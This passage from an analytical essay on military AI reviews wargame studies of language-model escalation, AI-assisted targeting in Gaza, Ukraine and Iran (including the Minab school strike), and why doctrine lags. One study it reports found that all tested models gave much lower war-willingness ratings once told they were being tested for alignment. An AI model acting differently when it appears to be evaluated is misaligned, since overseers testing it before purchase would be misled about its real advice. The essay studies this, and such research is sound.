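These rates look very different from Payne's 95%, partly because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of games that long would include it. The rest of the difference could come from the rules, the instructions, the models or the way one side's escalation provokes the other.

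All five answers agreed in only 43% of the escalation prompts. In 24%, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A staff that asked only once could therefore get a nuclear threat or a diplomatic approach by chance. But the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines, which came up in some of the models' reasoning, rather than a bias. There were no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether 10% is too high.

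### Why more runs do not remove a bias

Collecting hundreds of thousands of answers from a model cancels out only its random errors. Suppose experienced officials would recommend a nuclear threat in 5% of crises of a certain kind, and a model recommends one in 20%. An estimate from 100 runs of the model will typically fall within about four percentage points of 20%, and an estimate from 10,000 runs within less than half a point. Adding runs gives a more precise estimate of the model's rate but doesn't bring it closer to the officials' rate.

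In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was reproducing history instead of responding to the state of the game, a bias they compare to a butcher's thumb on the scale. Another thousand runs would presumably have given the same result.

Researchers can find a model's bias only by comparing the model with something outside it, such as expert decisions, historical cases or a game with a known best strategy. Other models help only if they do not share the bias. There are hardly any historical cases for checking a model's decision to use nuclear weapons.

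An AI referee can also add errors. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI referees rule twice on the same 378 actions from a different kind of exercise, using the same dice rolls each time. Between the two rulings, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed when a rulebook supplied a starting figure that the referee could adjust, and 14% to 16% changed when the referee decided freely. A side in a simulated crisis might therefore win a battle in one run and lose it in the next, even if every player acted the same way.

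### One sentence can change the advice

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts gave five facts: the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each was either high or low, which makes 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times, and then did so again with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt.

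Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because all of them became more concerned about civilians.

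The models may have changed their answers because the sentence indicated what the user wanted, rather than to conceal anything. Either way, this is a problem for a military that tests a model before buying it. If the test is obviously a safety test, the model may recommend war less readily than it would in a headquarters where nobody mentions human values.

The same sensitivity makes models easier to restrain. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action by how escalatory it was and ran ten games for each change they tried.

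| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation | 57% |

Without any changes, the countries took about six nuclear actions across the ten games, but they took none when the prompt asked for thoughts on de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since any user can make these changes at no cost.

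The results show that a model's tendency to escalate in such games is not fixed. However, Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so it is unclear whether the less escalatory advice was also better. The safeguard is also fragile because it depends on one extra instruction. A hurried officer could leave it out, or a commander could ask for "decisive options", and undo the effect without realising it.

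### What a test with commanders would look like

These studies show that models' advice in a crisis can be inconsistent and sensitive to wording, but not what a commander would do with that advice. Since people sometimes distrust software's advice and sometimes defer to it, a model that recommends a nuclear threat could make a commander more aggressive, have no effect, or start an argument that ends in a more careful decision.

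Researchers could test this by randomly assigning teams of officers and officials to play the same crisis with different kinds of advice. Some teams would get a model's recommendation to escalate, and others would get its recommendation to hold back. A third group would get the same recommendations under the name of a human staff officer, and a fourth would get none. Each team would write down a decision before seeing any advice and then decide again. The teams without advice would also decide twice, to keep the comparison fair.

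In some of the games, two teams should play each other, with advice from a language model for both, one or neither. After each turn, the researchers could ask each team what it meant by its last move and what it thought the other side meant. They could then count how often the advice led a team to mistake a gesture of restraint for weakness, as Claude did with GPT-5.2. Varying the time limit would show whether teams rely on the advice more when they are hurried.

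The main obstacle to testing this is the number of people needed. If 20% of teams without advice escalated and a model's advice doubled that share, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing just two groups would therefore take about 160 teams, or some 700 people if the teams were as large as those of Lamparth and colleagues, who recruited 214 people. Testing people one at a time would require fewer people, but it would leave out the discussion in which one team member might talk the others out of following the model.

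## What happened when AI sped up targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran?

Wargames give only limited evidence of how commanders use AI under pressure. Recent wars provide real cases, but most of what outsiders know about them comes from anonymous officials, companies with products to sell, and governments with reasons to defend themselves.

### Gaza

The Israeli military used two systems to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommended buildings, and Lavender picked out people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the war of May 2021, a machine that reporters identified as the Gospel produced 100 a day.

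In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the AI system Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and listed up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers put the error rate at about 10%, based on a check of several hundred cases.

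At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. A 10% error rate would mean that about 3,700 of those people were not militants, though the military did not strike everyone on the list. Checking that the target was male would have caught very few of these errors, because a policeman or a man who shared a militant's nickname would pass. The number of names also depended on the score at which Lavender marked someone, which people chose.

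The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. A database that ranks people could fit both descriptions, so the main disagreement is about how carefully analysts checked the names. Israel has published no records that would settle it.

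The officers also said that commanders had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant. If so, a perfectly accurate Lavender would still have led to many civilian deaths, which supports Lindsay's view that the rules of engagement did more harm than automation bias.

### Ukraine

Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-management system, shows friendly and enemy positions on a map that soldiers open in a web browser. Drone crews, satellite analysts and informants add information to the map. Volunteers built the first version and worked closely with the units that used it. Because the software runs on central servers, an update reaches every user at once, so new versions could arrive within days during the war.

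Fast updates are safer for a map than for a weapon. If an update to Delta puts a tank in the wrong field, a drone crew flying over that field will probably notice, and the programmers can fix the fault the same week. An error in a drone's targeting software may be harder to detect, because a strike on the wrong vehicle may also destroy the evidence that it was the wrong one.

The Ukrainian drone makers who spoke to Air Force Times in March 2026 leave the final strike to a person, mainly because of the risk to civilians. Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center said the operator gives the command "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Matviyuk does not object to autonomy in principle, and the company is working on drones that rely less on their operators, so the rule may change as the software improves. Jamming also makes the rule harder to keep, because an operator who loses the video link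 can no longer give the command.

The operator of a small drone can often watch the target until the last few seconds, but a crew that fires a cruise missile at coordinates from a list usually cannot, so somebody has to check the target before launch.

### How Maven works

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command, the American command for the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System to choose targets and assign forces to them. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a process with roughly these steps:

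1. Maven collects satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence.
2. It combines them into one picture of the battlefield, so that officers no longer have to consult eight or nine separate systems.
3. It lists possible targets and ranks them.
4. For each target, it finds the best-placed unit and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the weapons.
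5. An officer reviews the proposal and can act on it from the same screen.
6. After the strike, it reviews the damage reports and produces a new list.

Image-recognition software can find new or moving targets, such as a missile launcher on a road. Fixed targets, such as naval bases, usually come from lists that analysts have compiled over many years. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military's AI is designed mostly to find new or moving targets. Maven's poor accuracy in bad weather therefore matters more for launchers than for bases, whose locations are already recorded.

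Anthropic's language model Claude has been part of Maven since late 2024, but reporters differ about what it does. Klare writes that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. Air Force Times reports that Claude also drafts legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

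These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If an officer asks a model to rank every naval site near the Strait of Hormuz by importance, it can produce a new target list made up entirely of sites already in a database. The list will repeat any mistakes in those records, however well the model reasons. A legal justification drafted from the same records would repeat them too, and a busy lawyer might be reassured because it is fluently written.

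Klare reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from supplying the military because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI and other companies were taking over its role. Staff who had learned Claude's weak spots during the campaign would have to learn the weak spots of another model.

Users may stop looking for the software's weak spots. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. The targeter ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on the screen, with little view of why the software had flagged them. This is one anecdote, and accepting every suggestion does no harm while the suggestions are good, but someone who works this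 way is unlikely to notice if they get worse.

Armed forces seldom reveal which strikes used AI, so the public record of harm from such strikes is short. One exception is the American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, in which computer vision helped to find threats, according to a US official. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Airwars believes this was the first time any military had acknowledged civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes. The admission did not establish whether the software had made a mistake.

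### The pace of the campaign

American forces hit about 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said AI helped staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds so leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react.

It is less clear that AI made the number of strikes possible. According to Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. If those figures are right, the older system could have processed enough targets for even the first day's strikes, and the daily average afterwards was far below its capacity. Aircraft, missiles and crews probably limited the number of strikes more than the supply of targets did. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson also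 says that the pace of the first day "doesn't have to be because of AI".

The clearer gain was in staff time. In *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry said that staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes.

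A headquarters can use the time that targeting software saves to check its target list. In February 2026, the officials said, the Trump administration instead demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error for children this century. The school shared a walled compound with an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and its building had once belonged to the base.

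*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that bombs began to fall on Tehran at around 9:40 on the morning of a school day. Teachers in Minab phoned parents, asking them to collect their children, but many children were still waiting when the first missile struck. According to witness accounts collected by Airwars (2026), this was at about 11:20, and a second missile followed soon afterwards.

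Counts of the dead differ. Airwars identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and the Associated Press reports Airwars's upper estimate as 168. Iranian state media had also settled on 168, but in April the local prosecutor lowered the official total to 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives a figure of 182, which seems to come from reports that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Airwars's list of names is the best evidence for a minimum.

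American records still classified the site as a Guard facility, an error that was many years old by then. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website.

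At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, Congress's audit office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

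In a letter to Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after the analyst had raised concerns. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, after the playground markings had appeared in commercial pictures. Either the reported age is approximate, or people mistook the school in the images for the base they expected to see.

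### The checks before the strike

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders normally review a target. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says confidence in the site's military classification stayed high at every stage. Every reviewer relied on the same record, as in the earlier example of clinics that an old database lists as barracks.

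Several checks could have brought in other evidence. Albergotti reports that people normally look over a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that if they see an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Military experts did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. The comparison was well suited to spotting a new wall and a playground, but someone normally had to suspect a change before requesting it.

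The military can also check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command used the procedure.

A review by civilian-harm specialists was optional too, though it had become routine. These specialists map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. Hegseth had cut their numbers across the Pentagon by about 90%, and officials told Bloomberg that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. The team did not review the Minab site before the strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided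 not to involve it in planning.

Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts also ended the office's work on updating no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date. An updated list might have protected the school even if nobody had corrected the targeting database.

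In July, CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior commanders had bypassed alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform telling users to re-verify outdated intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises the report. Two of the sources told the CNN reporter Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

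A warning that much of a target list is old does not show which site has become a school, and commanders may have thought most of the entries were still correct. That would be a reason to sort the list before striking. In a hypothetical case where 600 of 1,000 targets carried such a warning and each took an analyst two hours to check, 50 analysts working 12-hour days could have finished in two days. If the real numbers were at all similar, commanders were choosing between striking on time and striking a few days later.

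According to the officials in Bloomberg's investigation, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know where this expectation came from. The staff seem to have relied on a check that Maven may never have performed, and to have treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. This is an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff were not accepting a recommendation.

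A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that no evidence shows its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises.

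The alerts are hard to reconcile with the misplaced trust. If they appeared in Maven, then it did show users warnings about old data, and staff were right to expect them. If they appeared somewhere else, a planner working in Maven might never have seen them. The published reports do not establish where the alerts appeared, although knowing this would show whether the main fault lay in the software's design or in the decision to override it.

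### The unpublished inquiry

Central Command opened a formal investigation in March, led by an officer from outside the command. The officer submitted findings in April, and Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By 22 November, the Pentagon had still given no official cause for the strike, 72news.ru (2026) reported.

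Sources told CNN's Cohen that Central Command had "locked down" its interviews with the people involved in the strike. They also said the Pentagon had not, as of early July, asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay reflected failures going back years.

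American forces were still striking Iran, and the investigation's lessons could have helped the commanders choosing targets, though there may be good reasons for keeping an investigation confidential. Kreps worries about forces that keep no record of what their software did. In this case, investigators had gathered testimony, but only a handful of officers could read it.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd (Hindustan Times). The mission concluded that American forces had not taken every feasible step to check what the building was, and that this "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

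The legal finding concerns what people failed to do. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former intelligence director at Central Command, similarly told a panel in March that a commander would ultimately answer for a lethal strike, not a machine or a software engineer. While the report remains unpublished, nobody outside the government can tell which commander that is.

### Speed, staff and training

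Supporters of fielding AI quickly could reasonably say that Minab supports using more AI. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make that error, since a web search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. Older methods have led to similar disasters, such as the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians after a misidentification. But a capable model can prevent such errors only if someone gives it the task, access to the right sources and the power to hold up a strike.

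Supporters also argue that waiting is dangerous because the enemy will not wait, which is much more persuasive for a missile launcher that is about to move than for a planned first strike. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as reacting in combat, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. The school was on a list that planners had years to check, and the United States helped to choose the day. A delay might have sacrificed some surprise, but the compound could not have moved.

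Nobody has published how many other records on the list of Iranian targets were as old as Minab's, so it is impossible to say whether the campaign was more or less accurate than slower ones. If 1% of the 13,000 targets had a similar fault, about 130 strikes would have hit the wrong thing.

The case better fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that good data and human judgement would become more valuable as AI made prediction easier. Maven could assemble a target list in minutes, but current records of each site were scarce, as were people with the time and authority to question the list. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Bloomberg that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for these jobs even in 2017.

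The Pentagon did not do what their theory would recommend. It expanded Maven, which made human judgement more valuable, while cutting the staff who assessed civilian harm, which left the military with less of that judgement. The episode comes close to the test suggested earlier, of whether a force can sharply cut its targeting staff and still choose targets as well. It is an imperfect test because the cuts fell on civilian-harm specialists rather than the whole targeting staff, and officials were unsure whether a review by those specialists would have caught the mistake.

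Kreps's warning about poor preparation also holds up, although Project Maven began in 2017, so its software had not come straight from a laboratory. Its use had grown quickly, and by the time of the war some users misunderstood what it did. An hour's training on which faults Maven does and does not check for might have corrected that. Weeks after the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven an official programme and called for all the services to adopt it by September.

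Haste cannot fully explain Minab, because the wrong classification survived for about a decade, mostly in peacetime, through several reviews unrelated to the rush in February. A slower campaign would have given the command a last chance to correct the record, but the command had already missed many chances when it had plenty of time.

### What brittleness and opacity explain

No public evidence shows that an AI model misread an image of the school or generated a false reason to strike it. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. The later accounts put more blame on reliance on AI, but they describe how people used it and do not identify a wrong output that a better model would have avoided.

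Brittleness therefore explains little about Minab. The record was out of date, and anyone using a paper card index with the same entry would have sent the missile to the same place. A detector trained on summer images can also fail when conditions change, but it fails in winter because of what it learned. A model that performed equally well in every climate could still have ranked the school as a naval target because of the old record.

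Opacity may explain more, though not the opacity of neural networks. Reviewers needed to know when someone had last confirmed what the building was and whether any other system held a conflicting note, not how Maven weighed one target against another. Software can display the date and any conflicting note without anyone interpreting a network. If Maven's screens hid the age of the record, that was a design fault engineers could fix, but if they showed it and commanders carried on, more transparency would not have helped.

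The opacity of the wider organisation probably mattered more. The analyst who logged the changes in 2019 could not ensure that target developers saw the note, and the developers had no easy way to find it. Staff did not know which checks their software carried out. An explainable model working from the same database would have shown, clearly and accurately, that it selected the site because the database listed it as a Guard naval facility.

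Minab is also weak evidence that AI models are reliable enough for targeting. The strike could go wrong without a model failing, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how often models fail. In Gaza, Lavender itself was wrong about 10% of the time, if the officers' account is right, and a 20-second review would have left most of those errors in place. Better records would have protected the school in Minab but would have done less to protect a man whom Lavender had scored too highly.

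## Does doctrine lag because AI is unreliable or because institutions are slow?

Doctrine can fall out of date for reasons that have little to do with AI, as the record behind the Minab strike did. If rules for military AI are late because the systems are brittle, the delay should shrink as models improve. But if the cause is that armed forces take years to agree, better models may lengthen the delay, because the same committees will have more software to write rules for.

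### Nine years of Maven

Project Maven launched in 2017, long enough ago that the dates of its adoption can help test whether unreliable AI or slow institutions hold doctrine back. Palantir's May 2024 contract for the Maven Smart System initially covered five of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every command used it by March 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Pentagon official James Mazol as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by late September.

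Formal status, training and test rules for the platform came much later than its use.

| Date | Use | Rules, training and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Project Maven begins and analyses live drone video | – |
| 2023 | An intelligence agency takes over the image-recognition work | That part becomes a permanent programme |
| May 2024 | Five commands get the Maven Smart System | – |
| March 2026 | All 11 commands use it | A memo orders permanent status for the platform and promises testing standards |
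| April 2026 | – | The Pentagon revises its joint targeting doctrine |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 people use it | Deadline for permanent status |

Permanent status, which the Pentagon calls being a "program of record", gives a system its own line in the budget. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed the memo nine days after the war with Iran began. He wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already had formal criteria for testing Maven's image-recognition models, but they didn't cover the whole platform that commanders were using to plan strikes.

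Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote the Georgetown study of Patriot and Aegis, gives a bureaucratic reason for the lack of training. She says in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that Maven had no formalised training "just because it wasn't a program of record". The services don't really start work on doctrine, training and staffing until they see that a system has that status. Some classes did exist, and an Army photograph taken that February shows a major who leads a joint doctrine team at the National Guard Bureau in one of them.

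Probasco also thinks that Maven grew quickly because it had very little structure, and that it would have grown more slowly with permanent status. If that is right, the manuals were late partly because of the same lack of structure that got useful software to commanders early.

### The official timetable

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) allows a nominal 300 days for revising a joint publication. Writers have 90 days to draft the revision. Coordination normally takes another 120, including 60 for the services, commands and other reviewers to comment on the draft, and time for a working group to settle disputes. The remaining 90 or so are for agreeing on what the revision should cover and preparing the final text. The 300 days exclude the assessment of the old publication beforehand and the legal review and signature afterwards.

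The time needed to write Army doctrine is "traditionally measured in years", according to *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026). *New Army Doctrine Highlights Understanding Complexity* (Roosevelt) reports that one edition of FM 5-0, the Army's manual on planning and running operations, took three years. Army writers now use language models to find historical examples and start drafts, though one writer expects to save time only "at the margins". In one case, a model based a test question on an outdated manual, and the person writing the test caught the error only because they knew the subject.

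AI companies release new models much faster than the military revises joint doctrine. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. A joint doctrine revision that began the day GPT-5 came out would have been less than halfway through when GPT-5.2 was released. The number of Maven users doubled in less time than a single revision takes.

These comparisons overstate the problem, because a good rule seldom depends on a particular model. "Before a strike, find out when somebody last confirmed what the building is" would have been sound advice in 2017 and will still be sound after ten more model releases. The Joint Chiefs also have faster procedures, including a 100-day change for limited updates, an urgent change, and a "doctrine note" that can fill a gap but isn't official doctrine. A short rule about old records could be issued through any of these.

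Some of the delay is deliberate. The Joint Chiefs base doctrine on "extant capabilities" and on lessons from operations, training and experiments, so doctrine writers are supposed to wait until those lessons exist. The Joint Chiefs' 2025 procedures relax this somewhat by providing for chapters on emerging practices and future challenges.

### What each explanation predicts

If brittleness causes the delay, doctrine should lag most where AI is least reliable, and doctrine writers should complain that they cannot describe a system whose behaviour changes with every update. If slow institutions cause it, doctrine for older technologies should have lagged similarly, and doctrine should come late even for software that works well.

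Maven does not fit the brittleness prediction. Its image recognition did badly in snow, jungle and poor visibility, yet it had formal evaluation criteria and became a permanent programme three years before the rest of Maven was due to. The part that puts many data feeds on one map had to wait, even though a shared map does not fail in snow. The rules for image recognition may have come first because engineers can score its output against the right answers.

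The reasons doctrine writers give in public for the lag are mostly about learning. In the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* (2026), Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine office, says that most of the past year's work went into fielding drones and finding out how to use them. He expects it to become clearer what the doctrine should say as units gain expertise.

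Creed was talking about drones, for which doctrine has also lagged. The Army revised FM 3-0, its main operations manual, in March 2025 to tell units to protect themselves against constant observation. A year later, the Army was still finishing its publication on using small drones in battle, although both sides in Ukraine had relied on them for years. A small drone with a human pilot is not opaque to its crew, so unreliable AI is a poor explanation for that delay.

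Cyber operations are another case. The Army was still completing a new cyber manual in August 2021, four years after the last update, according to FCW's *Army looks to revise cyber operations doctrine* (2021). Four years is a long time between editions in a field that changes so quickly, though the older manual was not necessarily wrong.

Officers also appear to have known roughly what the missing rules should cover. In *Effects of AI-Enhanced Decision-Making on Air Force Doctrine*, Major Matthew White, a finalist in a 2024 Air Force doctrine essay contest, lists the publications that the service would have to change because of AI. He wants targeting doctrine to specify where, when and how AI will support decisions, and where a human must step in. He could say this about a hypothetical system, without knowing how any real model behaves. However, an essay is much easier to finish than a manual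 that every service has to accept.

This evidence favours the institutional explanation, but the comparison is rough. No one has measured the delay in doctrine consistently across a large set of technologies, and it is hard to say when a technology "arrived". If doctrine took four years for most new equipment and nine for AI, brittleness might still explain some of the difference.

### A database older than the problem

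MIDB, the ageing database that held the outdated record of the Minab school, is clearer evidence of institutional delay because its faults are unrelated to machine learning. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began work on a replacement, MARS, in 2018.

The completion date for MARS has slipped several times. In November 2023 the agency's director expected it to be fully operational in 2025 (ClearanceJobs, *DIA Ramps Up New Database on Foreign Military Capabilities*, 2023). By October 2024 the date was 2026 (Defense One, *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late*, 2024). Defense Daily reported a target of early 2026, after which MIDB would retire (*DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*). But in June 2026 both databases were in use and the full switch was years behind schedule (Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles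 Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026).

Bloomberg also saw the Pentagon's non-public joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026. It still names MIDB as the authoritative database for target lists and no-strike lists, and states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for the many systems involved in targeting. In this case the equipment lagged behind up-to-date doctrine, and rewriting the doctrine would not have corrected any database records.

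Intelligence staff can catch up on outdated records when their leaders consider it urgent. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the agencies began updating several thousand old targets there, and needed more than a year to finish the critical ones. Updating the records on a country that nobody expects to fight next is likely to remain a low priority.

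Technical problems probably contributed too. *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a study by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that MIDB fed hundreds of other military systems, some of which would need expensive changes before they could connect to MARS. No single way of organising data could handle signals, text and images together. These difficulties are common when replacing any large, old computer system. GAO also found that future users were unsure how their feedback affected the DIA's choice of features, and that the DIA planned no significant upgrades to MIDB in the meantime.

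### Old ideas and false revolutions

Slow approval is only one way an institution can hold back a technology. *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023), an excerpt from the book *Information in War*, describes armed forces that pay for new equipment, set up units to test it, and then use it to do the same things as before. Its example is French radar between the world wars. France had early experiments and capable researchers, but its leaders did not settle on one line of development or fit radar into their ideas about how to fight. Britain built Chain Home, a network that linked radar stations to its air defences. The physics was the same in both countries, so the difference is hard to blame on the technology alone.

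Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo apply this to AI through a scenario set in 2040, in which a chairman of the Joint Chiefs despairs of generals who want algorithms for old-fashioned infantry attacks. The scenario illustrates their argument but is not evidence for it, and they consider this outcome less likely than plain bureaucratic resistance. They also proposed that one sign of real change would be the services having to rewrite core manuals such as FM 3-0. The Army revised FM 3-0 less than two years later because of drones, which suggests that war can change old ideas faster than laboratory research can.

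Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, fears the opposite mistake. In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) argues that the US military has repeatedly reorganised itself around technologies that disappointed it. In the 1950s the Army replaced its regiments with "Pentomic" divisions of five battle groups each, designed to spread out and survive on a nuclear battlefield. Tactical nuclear weapons proved politically unusable, and the battle groups were too small for long fighting. The transformation took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for its actual missions.

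Plummer uses both explanations. He argues that AI is still too brittle to justify redesigning the armed forces, because language models invent facts and simple camouflage defeats image recognition. But he suspects that the Pentagon is slow mainly because of bureaucratic inertia, which happens to be protecting it from its own enthusiasm for AI. On this account, brittleness justifies the delay but is not its main cause.

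The distinction matters because it affects what the Pentagon will do once AI is reliable enough. If it were waiting for reliability, it would speed up at that point, but if it is slow by habit, it will stay slow even though the delay no longer protects it from unreliable AI.

Plummer's argument is also about reorganising the force rather than writing rules for software already in use. Waiting to create new AI divisions does little harm if the technology is not ready, but it is much harder to defend a delay in telling 100,000 Maven users which checks they must do themselves. Plummer would presumably agree, since he wants independent testers to try to break any AI system before it helps to choose targets.

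### Is the pattern only American?

Both possible causes also exist in China. CNAS reported doubts there about trusting AI, and Kania found commanders reluctant to delegate even to people. A commander who doesn't trust subordinates to make decisions is unlikely to trust a program, even if it performs well in trials.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese doctrine lags without knowing when Chinese units received particular systems and when the rules for them appeared, and journal articles about trust do not give those dates. India is a better match for the American sequence because it deployed its Akashteer air-defence network before it had fully written the procedures.

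### Testing software that keeps changing

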